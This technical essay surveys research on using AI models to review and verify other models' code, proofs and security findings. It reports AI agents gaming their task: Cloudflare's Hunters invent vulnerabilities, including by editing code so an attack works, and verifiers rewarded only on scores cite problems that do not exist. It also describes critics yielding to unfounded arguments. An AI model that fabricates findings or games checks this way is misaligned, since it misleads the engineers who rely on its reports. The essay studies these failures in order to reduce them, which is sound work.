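Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, agreement was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

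Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. This makes it harder to find an independent reviewer, because the most accurate models also make the most similar mistakes.

Comparing the 60% with random choice overstates the effect of shared training, though. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, for people as well as models, and an error in the answer key would make several correct models appear to share a mistake. A second model's agreement is still weaker evidence than it appears, and for a checker that matters more than the cause.

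A more recent test has the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, and the best single model got 90.5%. (The vote also gave the weakest models as much say as the best one, so shared errors are only part of the reason it did worse.)

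Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the same company as the first, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever it matched a mistake in the key.

Familiarity may add to the problem. Earlier work cited by Khullar's team found that language models tend to prefer their own text, and linked this self-preference to how predictable the text is to the model judging it. Starting a new conversation doesn't make the text any less predictable to that model. Self-preference isn't always a fault, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

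In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect across 37 models and nine sets of problems. They measured how much a solver's accuracy would rise if it kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. Verifiers helped least with their own answers, somewhat more with answers from related models, and most with answers from other model families. The more a solver's answers resembled the verifier's own, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted.

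Part of this result has a less damning explanation. Two of the families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, already checked their work while solving in 96% and 73% of their answers, respectively. The mistakes that remained had passed one check by the same model, so they were probably the ones it was least able to detect. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) similarly proposes that a stronger model's remaining errors are deeper, to explain why weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The strongest models in Lu's experiment also checked weaker models from other families, which leave more mistakes to catch.

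### Ten kinds of review on the same 150 errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these kinds of review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, the same model then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Song ran ten kinds of review three times each on every artifact, for 900 sessions, then excluded 14 failed sessions and one run of 30 sessions whose records looked unreliable.

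Reviewers received neutral instructions to verify the artifact and find any errors, with a list of five things to check. Some reviewers also saw the original request, which served as the requirements. The table gives average scores in percent, and F1 again combines precision and recall.

| Reviewer | Saw the request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 28.6 | 38.4 | 32.3 |
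| GPT-5.4 | No | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Claude, fresh session | No | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Claude, same conversation | Yes | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 30.6 | 24.9 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 35.1 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude, fresh session | Yes | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Claude, second pass in the same conversation | Yes | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

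GPT-5.4 had the highest score, but its lead over Claude's fresh-session review (32.3% against 28.6%) was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 had also seen the request, which Claude had not. With the same prompt as Claude, GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%, which was not significantly better either. The two may still differ, since a test on 30 artifacts can easily miss a difference of this size. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude on its own work, so changing the model was not enough by itself to improve checking.

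Only the second pass in the same conversation was significantly worse than the fresh-session review. In the prompt for that pass, the model was thanked, told it might have missed something, and asked to focus on parts it had not mentioned before. That wording may have lowered the score by discouraging the model from repeating errors it had already reported.

In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), a single review in the original conversation did about as well as one in a fresh session. The paper first reported that the fresh session was better, but the corrected version withdrew that conclusion after an audit of one self-review run. In that run, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been the model's own output. Without that run, the difference could be due to chance. Khullar's team therefore provides better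 evidence for starting a new conversation.

Withholding the request had no clear effect. It raised F1 by 2 to 3 points for the two Gemini models and barely changed GPT-5.4's overall score. However, GPT-5.4 scored higher with the request than without it on code (37.2% against 29.8%) and lower on scripts (15.4% against 25.8%). Song suggests that a reviewer without the request has to judge the work on its merits instead of checking off requirements. That can help only with errors that are detectable from the artifact alone.

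The ranking also changed with the kind of artifact. These are F1 scores in percent:

| Artifact | Claude, fresh session | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no request | GPT-5.4, with request | GPT-5.4, no request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7 | 23.4 | 37.2 | 29.8 |
| Tutorials | 24.5 | 38.1 | 42.1 | 40.7 |
| Scripts | 20.7 | 25.6 | 15.4 | 25.8 |

Claude did best on its own code, where its precision was higher, but on tutorials all six cross-model reviews beat all four reviews by Claude. Language may partly explain the tutorial result, because in one run Claude wrote 20 of its 30 fresh-session reviews in English, while the scoring program searched for keywords from the Korean descriptions of the errors. But Claude's other reviews were mostly in Korean and also did badly on tutorials, so language can't be the whole explanation.

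Each artifact contained one error of each of five types. The next table shows the percentage of these errors that reviewers found. The Gemini and GPT reviewers in this table had seen the request.

| Type of error | Claude, fresh session | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 48 | 35 | 48 | 58 |
| Contradiction | 37 | 33 | 38 | 53 |
| Problem in real use | 13 | 9 | 9 | 26 |
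| Recoverability gap | 19 | 7 | 16 | 34 |
| Missing functionality | 19 | 17 | 14 | 21 |

(Song's label for the fourth type is "recoverability gaps", though the matching question in the prompt asked what a reader might misunderstand.)

Each reviewer found only 14% to 21% of the missing functionality. GPT-5.4 beat Claude by 10 to 16 percentage points on the other four types of error but by only 2 on this one. Using another model did very little to help find omissions, which fits the evidence from medical notes that a checker needs a list of what should be there.

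Cross-model review also produced its own kind of false alarm. Song's keyword search classified 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from outside models as caused by the reviewer's own outlook or gaps in its knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool connected with Claude did not exist. A reviewer unfamiliar with a new software library can make the same mistake about good code.

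### One review of each kind

Two reviewers with similar scores can still be worth combining if they find different errors. In the first run, one fresh-session review by Claude and one review by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64, a statistically significant difference. All four reviews used the same prompt without the request.

GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself in that run, as many as the two Claude reviews together. It is fairer to compare the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 artifacts where both reviews had succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that could be chance. So the gain may come from having a better reviewer in the pair rather than from using two different models. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 85 to 87.

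The 85 is also near the top of the range Song observed. Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the run that found 56. With other combinations of runs, mixed pairs found as few as 67.

Giving one model different roles might be an easier way to get different findings. Song had each of three models examine two programs for security flaws as an attacker, a defender and a software architect. Findings overlapped by 23% on average when the role changed and by 15% when the model changed. Nobody checked whether the findings were real, so low overlap could also mean that the reviewers invented different faults.

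The main experiment has several limitations. An automatic matcher decided whether a finding referred to a planted error, and it could give credit for naming the right line without identifying the problem. Nobody checked its decisions by hand. It also counted real defects that Song hadn't planted as false alarms, so the precision figures are probably too low. The records of Claude's reviews were transcriptions without the raw output. The experiment used only one outside model at each level of ability, so the results can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better one. The prompts were neutral, so the experiment doesn't show how a hostile instruction would affect these reviewers.

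The planted errors may make outside models look less useful than they are. Claude knew they were errors when it inserted them. If an error came from a false belief, Claude would presumably hold that belief in every new conversation, while a model with different training might not. Song also examined natural errors by reanalysing an older collection of 900 responses, 649 of them faulty. A mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty responses than two reviews by the model that had written them, a difference that could easily be chance. But the models were much older, and the two same-model reviews differed only in the wording of their prompts.

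### A different reviewer or a stronger one

An experiment can separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a stronger one only if at least two models each review their own work and the other's. Xiang and colleagues ran such an experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 medium and hard programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a final program, which could be the original draft. The table shows the share of final programs that passed the hidden tests.

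| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's programs and broke 5, while GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's programs and broke 13. An outside reviewer therefore broke more programs than it repaired when it was weaker than the writer.

Across both writers, 87.9% of the final programs passed when models reviewed their own drafts, compared with 86.2% when they reviewed each other's. Using a different model as the reviewer gave no advantage on average. The reviewer's strength mattered more, since 90.5% of the programs passed after a review by Claude and 83.6% after one by GPT-5.5.

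The experiment partly tested programming ability, because a strong reviewer could discard the draft and solve the problem again. Claude's pass rate was slightly higher when it wrote its own program than when it reviewed GPT-5.5's. At least one repair only removed formatting that had stopped the test program from reading the code. A review that reports findings without changing the code would avoid some of the damage caused by edits, and it might also give differences between the models more chance to matter.

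A small experiment, described in an August 2026 blog post by clementzach, points the other way. Two inexpensive models from OpenAI and Google reviewed programs written by themselves and by each other. After adjusting for which model wrote the code and which reviewed it, the odds of detecting a real bug were about a third lower when the same model did both. But the share of programs that were faulty after the attempted repairs was about the same either way, and the analysis did not compare false alarms. This is weak evidence, though the adjustment does help separate the effect of using a different model from how well each model writes or reviews code.

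If a team can run only one extra review, a fresh session with the strongest model available is probably the best choice, even if that model wrote the code. With two reviews, it makes sense to use strong models from different developers, because Song's mixed pair did at least as well as either model paired with itself.

### How many errors did both reviewers miss?

After two reviews, a team can use capture-recapture to estimate how many errors are left, as long as someone has removed the false alarms first. Ecologists use this method to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

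In Song's first run, Claude found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 were on both lists. Claude had therefore found 35 of GPT-5.4's 64 errors, or about 55%. If those 64 are a fair sample of all the errors, Claude found about 55% of the total, and the total is

56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102.

The two reviewers found 56 + 64 − 35 = 85 different errors, so by the estimate 17 remained undiscovered. But Song had planted 150 errors, so the reviewers had missed 65.

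The estimate is too low because the 64 errors were not a fair sample. They were errors that one language model could find, so another was likely to find them too. If the two reviews had been independent, with every error equally easy to find, they would have shared about 24 errors (56 × 64 / 150) instead of 35. A larger overlap lowers the estimate, making it look as if few errors remain. If both reviewers had found exactly the same 56 errors, the estimate would have been 56, with none left to find.

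The result is what we would expect if, for example, 102 of the errors were findable and neither model could find the other 48. The reviewers would then have missed 17 findable errors by chance and all 48 of the others, which adds up to the 65 that remained. The real errors surely varied more gradually from easy to hard, but the effect is the same. The method estimates how many errors reviewers like these could find, and it gives very little information about the ones they can't.

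The estimate is even more misleading when both sessions use the same model. The two fresh-session reviews together found 64 errors; one found 56 and the other either 37 or 29. The formula then gives a total of 71 or 77, so a team would conclude that only about 7 to 13 errors were left, when 86 were left.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer looks only for security flaws and the other only for missing features, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will give far too many remaining errors. Two general reviews by language models are more likely to miss the same errors, which makes the estimate too low, so a team should treat the result as a minimum.

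## How are a fault-finder's false alarms removed?

Before anyone acts on a finding, other agents can try to disprove it. This can remove most false alarms, but it also discards some real defects, and few developers have measured how many. A rejection is most trustworthy when it is based on a test or a cited line of code. Agreement among the agents is much weaker evidence, because agents built on similar models can all make the same mistake.

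Suppose a critic receives the four findings from the adversarial pass on the refund endpoint and an instruction to assume each is wrong. The critic reads the rest of the service, finds the code that caps refunds and the code that blocks negative amounts, and rejects both false alarms. Precision rises from 2/4 to 2/2. Recall stays at 2/3 because a critic that only judges findings can't add the double-payment bug that the first pass missed.

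Suspicion makes a reviewer report more defects, but it makes a critic let fewer reports through. Like the reviewer, the critic can be too suspicious. It might reject the ledger finding without opening `send_money`, arguing that the function presumably writes to the ledger. Recall would then drop to 1/3.

### What a rejection is worth

A high rejection rate doesn't show that a refutation stage works. Say that 20 of 100 findings are real and the stage rejects 79. If it picks them at random, about 4 of the 21 survivors are real and precision is still 20%. If it keeps 18 real findings and only 3 false alarms, precision is 86%. In general,

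odds after = odds before × (share of real findings kept) / (share of false alarms kept),

where the odds are those that a finding is real. The random stage keeps 21% of both kinds, so the odds stay at 1 to 4. The good one keeps 90% of the real findings and 3.75% of the false alarms, which multiplies the odds by 24.

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) measured both shares for agents that filter warnings from static analysis tools, which scan code for suspicious patterns without running it. The main test set had 2,740 small Java programs, about half with a planted vulnerability. The tools flagged more than 92% of the harmless programs. One harmless program stored a user's input under one key and a fixed value under another, then ran a command containing the fixed value. The tools warned of an attack because they didn't track which value the program retrieved.

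The best agent cut the share of harmless programs still flagged to 6.3%. It removed between three and four false alarms for each real vulnerability it discarded, and the odds that a remaining warning was real rose about elevenfold. This made it a good filter, but it discarded 314 of the real vulnerabilities the tools had already found, about 22%, and a team that relied on it would have shipped them. It discarded some types of flaw much more often than others.

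A critic also needs to be able to explore the surrounding code. On a newer set of warnings about C and C++ code, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 identified 95.5% of the false alarms, compared with 36.4% for a plain prompt. Xiong and Zhang attribute the gain mainly to moving between files and working over several turns.

These warnings came from fixed rules, and there is no particular reason to expect a language model to make the same mistakes. A critic that judges another model's findings may repeat the mistake that produced them, but it can still remove many false alarms. *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks through Multi-Agent Flaw Discovery* (2026) describes a system in which one agent looks for flaws and another checks each finding against the code and the specification. Adding the second agent cut false alarms from 62 to 19, and the system still found 15 of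 the 22 known flaws.

A failed attempt to confirm something can be poor evidence against it. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models' step-by-step solutions by turning each one into a small program, changing the question, and comparing the program's answer with the model's answer to the changed question. The two answers matched for 54.5% of the correct solutions and 16.4% of the wrong ones. A match multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 3.3, but a mismatch multiplies the odds that it is wrong by only 1.84. This is because the model often gets the changed question wrong, which produces a mismatch even when the original reasoning was sound. The method therefore uses matches to promote solutions but never demotes a solution because of a mismatch.

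Similarly, if a critic tries to trigger the double payment and fails, the defect may not exist, or the two requests may not have overlapped.

### Refute-or-Promote, stage by stage

*Refute-or-Promote* gives the most detailed account of a refutation stage in real use. In it, Abhinav Agarwal describes a 31-day search for defects in seven targets, including the encryption library OpenSSL, several compilers and the official C++ standard.

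The first stage, candidate generation, is designed for coverage. At least three agents search in parallel, each in a different part of the code and with different starting material, such as past defects, the most frequently edited files, the text of a specification or a checklist of bug types. Each agent must explain why its finding might not be exploitable. After a few findings have gone through the later stages, the agents receive the results and search again.

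Four stages follow:

- In stage A, one agent argues that the finding is real and two argue that it isn't. The two opponents see only the claim, without the first agent's reasoning. The finding survives if neither opponent can refute it from the code and the advocate has a plausible account of how someone could exploit it.
- In stage B, two agents argue for the finding and three against. One opponent sees all the earlier analysis, one sees only the claim, and the third, a stronger model, gets a selective summary.
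- In stage C, an agent tests the finding by running code. Other agents challenge its severity rating, and they lowered the rating in eight of the nine cases that Agarwal measured.
- In stage D, a model from another family gets a short summary and a few places to start reading, and makes its own critique.

To support the complaint that a refund could exceed the original price, the advocate in stage A would describe a $900 refund on a $300 order. An opponent would then cite the line that caps the amount. The complaint that refunds are not recorded in the ledger would go on to stage C, because nobody could cite a line that writes to the ledger. There, an agent would make one refund and count the ledger entries.

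Withholding context is meant to stop critics from adopting the advocate's framing. Agarwal supports this with Song's result on fresh sessions, but Song has since withdrawn that result. The experiment by Khullar and colleagues is better support, although it concerned a model's own work rather than someone else's argument.

The process rejected about 135 of roughly 171 security findings, or 79%. Agarwal developed the protocol during this work and applied its final version to two targets, the colour-management library lcms2 and the encryption library wolfSSL, where it rejected 25 of 30 findings.

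Stage A removed about 63% of the findings, and stage B removed about 42% of the remainder. These shares are rough because Agarwal assigned the rejections to stages afterwards. They would leave about 37 findings after stage B. About 36 survived, which leaves room for only about one more rejection, but the paper attributes about five to the model from another family. In one campaign, that model also found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that the first family of models had approved, along with three bugs they had missed.

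Outsiders confirmed that some of the surviving findings were real. Four received numbers in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and the C++ committee accepted a correction to its standard. But nobody checked how many of the 135 rejected findings were real, so we can't judge from the 79% alone how well the filter separated real defects from false alarms. Agarwal worked alone, wrote the protocol down afterwards, and never removed a stage to see what difference it made. The stages may each catch a different kind of mistake, as Agarwal suggests, or one or two of them may catch nearly all the mistakes.

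### Two unanimous mistakes

Agarwal describes the protocol's two worst failures. The first happened before the protocol required a test by execution. In a campaign of more than 80 agents, ten dedicated reviewers, including one on a stronger model, unanimously confirmed a flaw in OpenSSL's code for handling encrypted messages.

The supposed flaw would have allowed a Bleichenbacher attack, in which the attacker sends many altered copies of an encrypted message and watches how the software responds. If the response reveals whether the decrypted contents have valid padding (filler in a fixed format), the attacker can gradually work out the secret.

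All the reviewers assumed that valid padding meant OpenSSL had recovered the real key and would respond differently. That is true only of the original message. When an altered copy happens to have valid padding, OpenSSL gets a wrong key, which fails a later integrity check, and the outcome looks the same as for invalid padding. Another agent with a fresh context compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two with wrong keys returned identical values, so an attacker would have learned nothing. Agarwal added the compulsory test after this.

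Why did ten reviewers add so little? If their errors had been independent, a unanimous mistake would have been very unlikely. By the formula that Ma and colleagues applied to tests, though, ten reviewers whose verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or fewer than two independent ones. (The 0.5 is only an illustration; nobody measured the correlation here.)

The second failure was the opposite of the first. An agent had found that a size calculation in lcms2 could overflow, meaning the result could be too large for the space set aside for it. The critics unanimously rejected the finding and marked it "DO NOT FILE". They argued that an attacker would need a file of at least 174 MB and had no plausible way to deliver one.

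Then an agent with a different task searched through possible file dimensions and found a 4.8 KB file that triggered the overflow, about 36,000 times smaller than the supposed minimum. The finding is now a catalogued vulnerability. The generation pass saved it only because the person in charge could overrule the critics, since the protocol has no automatic step for reviving a rejected finding. Agarwal proposes adding an agent that argues for a finding after every unanimous rejection, but hasn't tested the idea.

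In each case, the critics relied on a factual assumption that nobody had tested. Tests can also be wrong. In the wolfSSL campaign, a program written to demonstrate a leak of secret data detected a value it had computed itself, so it appeared to confirm a leak that the library didn't have.

### When critics agree too easily

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested a much smaller arrangement, with one reviewer and one critic. A main agent writes code, and the reviewer looks for bugs. The critic then checks whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any. The two exchange comments until they agree, for at most five rounds, and nobody may edit the code during the exchange. The main agent then revises the code, and the process repeats until the reviewer and critic agree straight away that nothing is wrong.

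All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qiu and Gill used three benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, where the agent solves programming problems; SWE-PRBench, where it reviews real pull requests; and SWE-bench Verified, where it fixes reported issues in real projects. In MARS, an earlier method, three agents review independently and a fourth combines their comments.

| Method | LiveCodeBench, problems solved | SWE-PRBench, F1 | SWE-bench Verified, issues fixed |
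|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | | 71.6% |
| Self-criticism | 77% | | |
| One reviewer | 77% | 0.495 | |
| Two independent reviewers | 75% | 0.503 | |
| MARS | 82% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 0.457 | 75.2% |
| Reviewer and critic, with cited code | | 0.533 | |

On LiveCodeBench, the reviewer and critic raised the share of problems solved from 77% to 87%, or about ten more of the 105 problems. Some of that gain may come from extra revisions, because the main agent could revise its code several times with a critic but only once with a single reviewer. The lead over MARS is only about five problems and could be due to chance.

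The same arrangement came last at reviewing pull requests, behind a single reviewer. Qiu and Gill examined individual cases and found two causes.

In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug and added two or three tentative concerns. The critic endorsed them all and added a speculative bug of its own. A later step turned each concern into a separate comment, and the judge model marked three of the five comments as fabricated. The critic had been told to look for missed bugs as well as false ones, so it could add false alarms to the review it was supposed to correct.

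In the other case, the reviewer approved the code and the critic correctly objected. The reviewer replied with a confident argument that cited no code, and the critic gave in, so the final review omitted a real bug. MARS, whose reviewers never talk to each other, caught the bug. Qiu and Gill call this failure false consensus, because the final review reads as if two agents had independently checked the code and found it sound.

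They changed only the prompts. Instead of simply agreeing or disagreeing, the critic now had to choose among three verdicts:

- it agrees, and the reviewer keeps every finding;
- it disagrees and cites code that contradicts a finding, and the reviewer revises or drops that finding;
- it has a doubt but no code to cite, and the reviewer must then cite code that either confirms the finding or refutes it.

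The F1 score rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the five. This is encouraging, but Qiu and Gill appear to have written the new rule after studying failures on the same 100 pull requests they used to test it, which tends to inflate the score. The scoring also counts a comment as correct only if it matches one from the human reviewers, so a real bug the reviewers missed counts as a false alarm. And we can't tell from the F1 score alone whether the rule removed false alarms or preserved real findings.

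A rule that requires reviewers to cite code may make it hard to defend a finding that something is missing from the code. A reviewer whose ledger finding was questioned would have to cite the specification and show that no part of the code meets it, which the rule doesn't clearly allow.

On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu and Gill's arrangement with the original two verdicts fixed 18 more of the 500 issues than the same agent without review, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process. One failure shows that a critic should also check whether a reviewer's concern falls within the request. An issue in the astronomy library Astropy asked for a new option when writing tables. The reviewer raised the case of someone reading a table separately, and the critic didn't reject this as outside the request. The main agent then added code for reading tables, removed an existing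 setting, and failed the hidden tests. Without review, the agent had solved the issue in 24 lines.

### Critics trained to judge critiques

Instead of writing better prompts, developers can train a model to judge criticism. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did this for mathematical proofs. They first trained a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If experts gave the proof a score of s and the verifier gave it s′, the verifier's reward was

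1 − |s′ − s|.

The reward doesn't depend on the list of problems. If a proof deserves a 0, the verifier can give it a 0, cite a gap that doesn't exist and still earn the full reward. Such training can therefore encourage invented reasons, like those Jin and Chen found in rejections of correct code.

Shao and colleagues added what they call meta-verification. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used those ratings to train a second model to judge whether the cited problems exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by this second model's rating m:

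(1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

The verifier now gets almost no reward for a correct score with an invented reason. The average rating of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. Those ratings came from the same model that had supplied the training reward, so some of the improvement could be the verifier learning to write analyses that this model rates highly. Expert ratings from before and after the change would have been stronger evidence.

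Meta-verification also works as a refutation stage. To label a new proof, the researchers had the verifier write several independent analyses. When an analysis reported a problem, they collected several assessments of that analysis and counted it as valid only if a majority confirmed the problem. A proof received a low score only if enough of its lowest-scoring analyses were valid. If no reported problem was confirmed, they labeled the proof correct. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labeling, and the researchers report that spot checks agreed well with expert judgment. They argue that it works because confirming a problem someone has pointed out is easier than finding one.

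Newer models still sometimes reject invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models judge 888 proofs that experts had already analyzed. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, correctly rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its reasons also had to match the experts' analysis. So about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons. Across all the models, requiring matching reasons lowered the score by an average of 12.3 points.

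Kong and colleagues used a model to compare the reasons, and it agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. But that model was given the experts' analysis. A critic in ordinary work doesn't have one, so it is unlikely to be as reliable.

False alarms can easily build up again in their own verifier. It checks each proof eight times, because a single check often misses a subtle error, and accepts the proof only if it passes every check. If each check independently rejected 5% of sound proofs, eight checks would reject 34% of them. The training data also biased the verifier towards rejecting proofs, since most of the expert-annotated proofs were faulty. To compensate, the researchers had models repair faulty proofs and added about 1,200 of the repaired ones as examples of sound work.

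*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses meta-verification only to produce training examples, so the finished system runs without it. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) extends meta-verification to images, where the verifier marks the region in which it detects an error. Training with separate rewards for the verdict and the location gave more accurate results than training with a joint reward.

### Cloudflare's validators

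Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, has built refutation into a system that scans the company's code. According to Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), agents called Hunters deliberately report too much, because small weaknesses can combine into a serious attack. If a Hunter reports nothing, the system treats the search as shallow and runs it again. This rule encourages agents to invent findings. In Cloudflare's examples, an agent might edit the source code until its attack works and then report the bug it created, or prove that a function designed to run commands does so and report that as a critical vulnerability.

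A Hunter must first state who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses, and supply a test that demonstrates the flaw on the unmodified code. Ordinary software checks that the files named in the report exist and that the test and proposed patch are well formed. Then a separate agent, the Validator, tries to disprove the finding. The Validator can't report findings of its own, so it can't add speculative bugs the way Qiu and Gill's critic did. Findings that survive go to a second system running on a different model, which merges duplicates and judges whether an attacker could reach the flaw in the company's live services.

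By June 2026, the Hunters had produced 20,799 findings, of which about 12,057 survived validation. Findings from another scanner brought the total in the second system to 13,841. That system set aside 5,442 as duplicates and 1,154 as low-risk or assigned to the wrong code, which left 7,245 for engineers to act on. As in Theori's scans, merging duplicates accounts for much of the reduction.

Cloudflare doesn't claim to know how many real flaws the process discards, since nobody has a complete list of the bugs in its code. It reports that the share of findings rejected at validation fell from 40% to 11%, and attributes the drop to giving the Hunters better background information. That is plausible, but the share would also fall if the Validator had become more lenient. To tell which happened, Cloudflare could plant known flaws and known false alarms among the findings and count how many of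 each pass validation.

Cloudflare treats a finding without a working test as fake. *PROBE* (2026) also uses agents to look for bugs and a validator to check them, but its validator may not reject a finding just because nobody could build a demonstration. It can instead confirm the finding by reasoning, with low confidence. Its instructions also tell it not to lean towards rejection and to cite specific code whenever it rejects a finding. Even when a demonstration succeeds, the validator must also establish that the faulty code is reachable and behaves as claimed before it confirms the finding.

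If no agent managed to write the carefully timed test that exposes the double payment, Cloudflare's rule would discard a real defect, while PROBE's would let it through with a warning that nobody had demonstrated it. PROBE's rule would also let through more arguments like the one about OpenSSL's padding. I expect a team with thousands of findings to prefer Cloudflare's rule, and a team that handles payments to accept the extra work PROBE's rule creates.

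### What unfiltered reports cost curl

The curl project paid for reports of security flaws from April 2019 until January 31, 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, described ending the scheme as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

The invented reports soon stopped. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that about 15% to 16% of reports now described a confirmed vulnerability, slightly more than before AI-written reports became common. Many of the others described ordinary bugs. The end of payments may have driven away people who submitted whatever a chatbot produced, but models were also improving quickly, and we can't tell from curl's experience how much each contributed.

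The workload grew anyway, because reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. Maintainers had to verify each claim, write a fix, find out when the bug first appeared and explain it to users, which Stenberg said took up almost all of the working day. A refutation stage can spare them the false reports, but it doesn't reduce the work on real bugs.

A finding that only a model has "confirmed" may still be a false alarm. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg recounts that curl received a scan in May by Anthropic's model Mythos, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug. The other three were false alarms about limitations that curl's documentation already describes, so a critic with access to the documentation might have rejected them.

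A larger batch arrived in November from a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, it reported 45 vulnerabilities, which the maintainers sorted as follows:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it described. The batch's precision is 91% if all bugs count but 11% if only vulnerabilities do, partly because curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability.

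A critic that checks claims against the code would have passed most of the 36, since the code did misbehave. The maintainers rejected the label because they thought the problems were unlikely to hurt anyone. Cloudflare's second system can check a finding against the company's own live services, but curl's maintainers can't do the same, because curl runs inside billions of phones, cars and servers they never see. They can't ignore the scanner either, because it also found a flaw in curl's upload handling that Stenberg counts among the worst in a long time.

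## How is adversarial review of AI-written code set up before release?

Several large software companies now have an AI agent review nearly every code change before release. The agent can usually read all of a project's code, and it is instructed to hold back findings that probably aren't worth a programmer's time. Such a reviewer is much less adversarial than a model instructed to find fault. People still approve most important changes, although some companies let low-risk ones through without human approval.

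### What the reviewer sees

The simplest design is to put the code change in a prompt and ask a model to find bugs. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes an early attempt at this that produced vague suggestions, reports of nonexistent syntax errors, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. When GPT-5 saw only the code change, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Lowering the threshold for reporting a problem could not have done both, so the reviewer must have become better at telling real problems from false ones. OpenAI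 added the two abilities together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Putting more context into the prompt can make reviews worse. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, had eight models review pull requests without letting them look anything up. Given the change and a short summary, they found 15% to 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. All eight did worse when Kumar added information about the surrounding code, and worse again with information about the tests. Kumar attributes this to attention spread over long inputs, but length is an unlikely cause, because the fullest prompts had only about 2,500 tokens, compared with 2,000 for the shortest. *AACR-Bench* (2026) examined failures and found that the snippets added by an automatic search were often irrelevant to the problem. An agent can instead fetch what it needs. For example, it can search the service for a cap on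 refunds to check whether the refund endpoint can pay out more than the purchase price.

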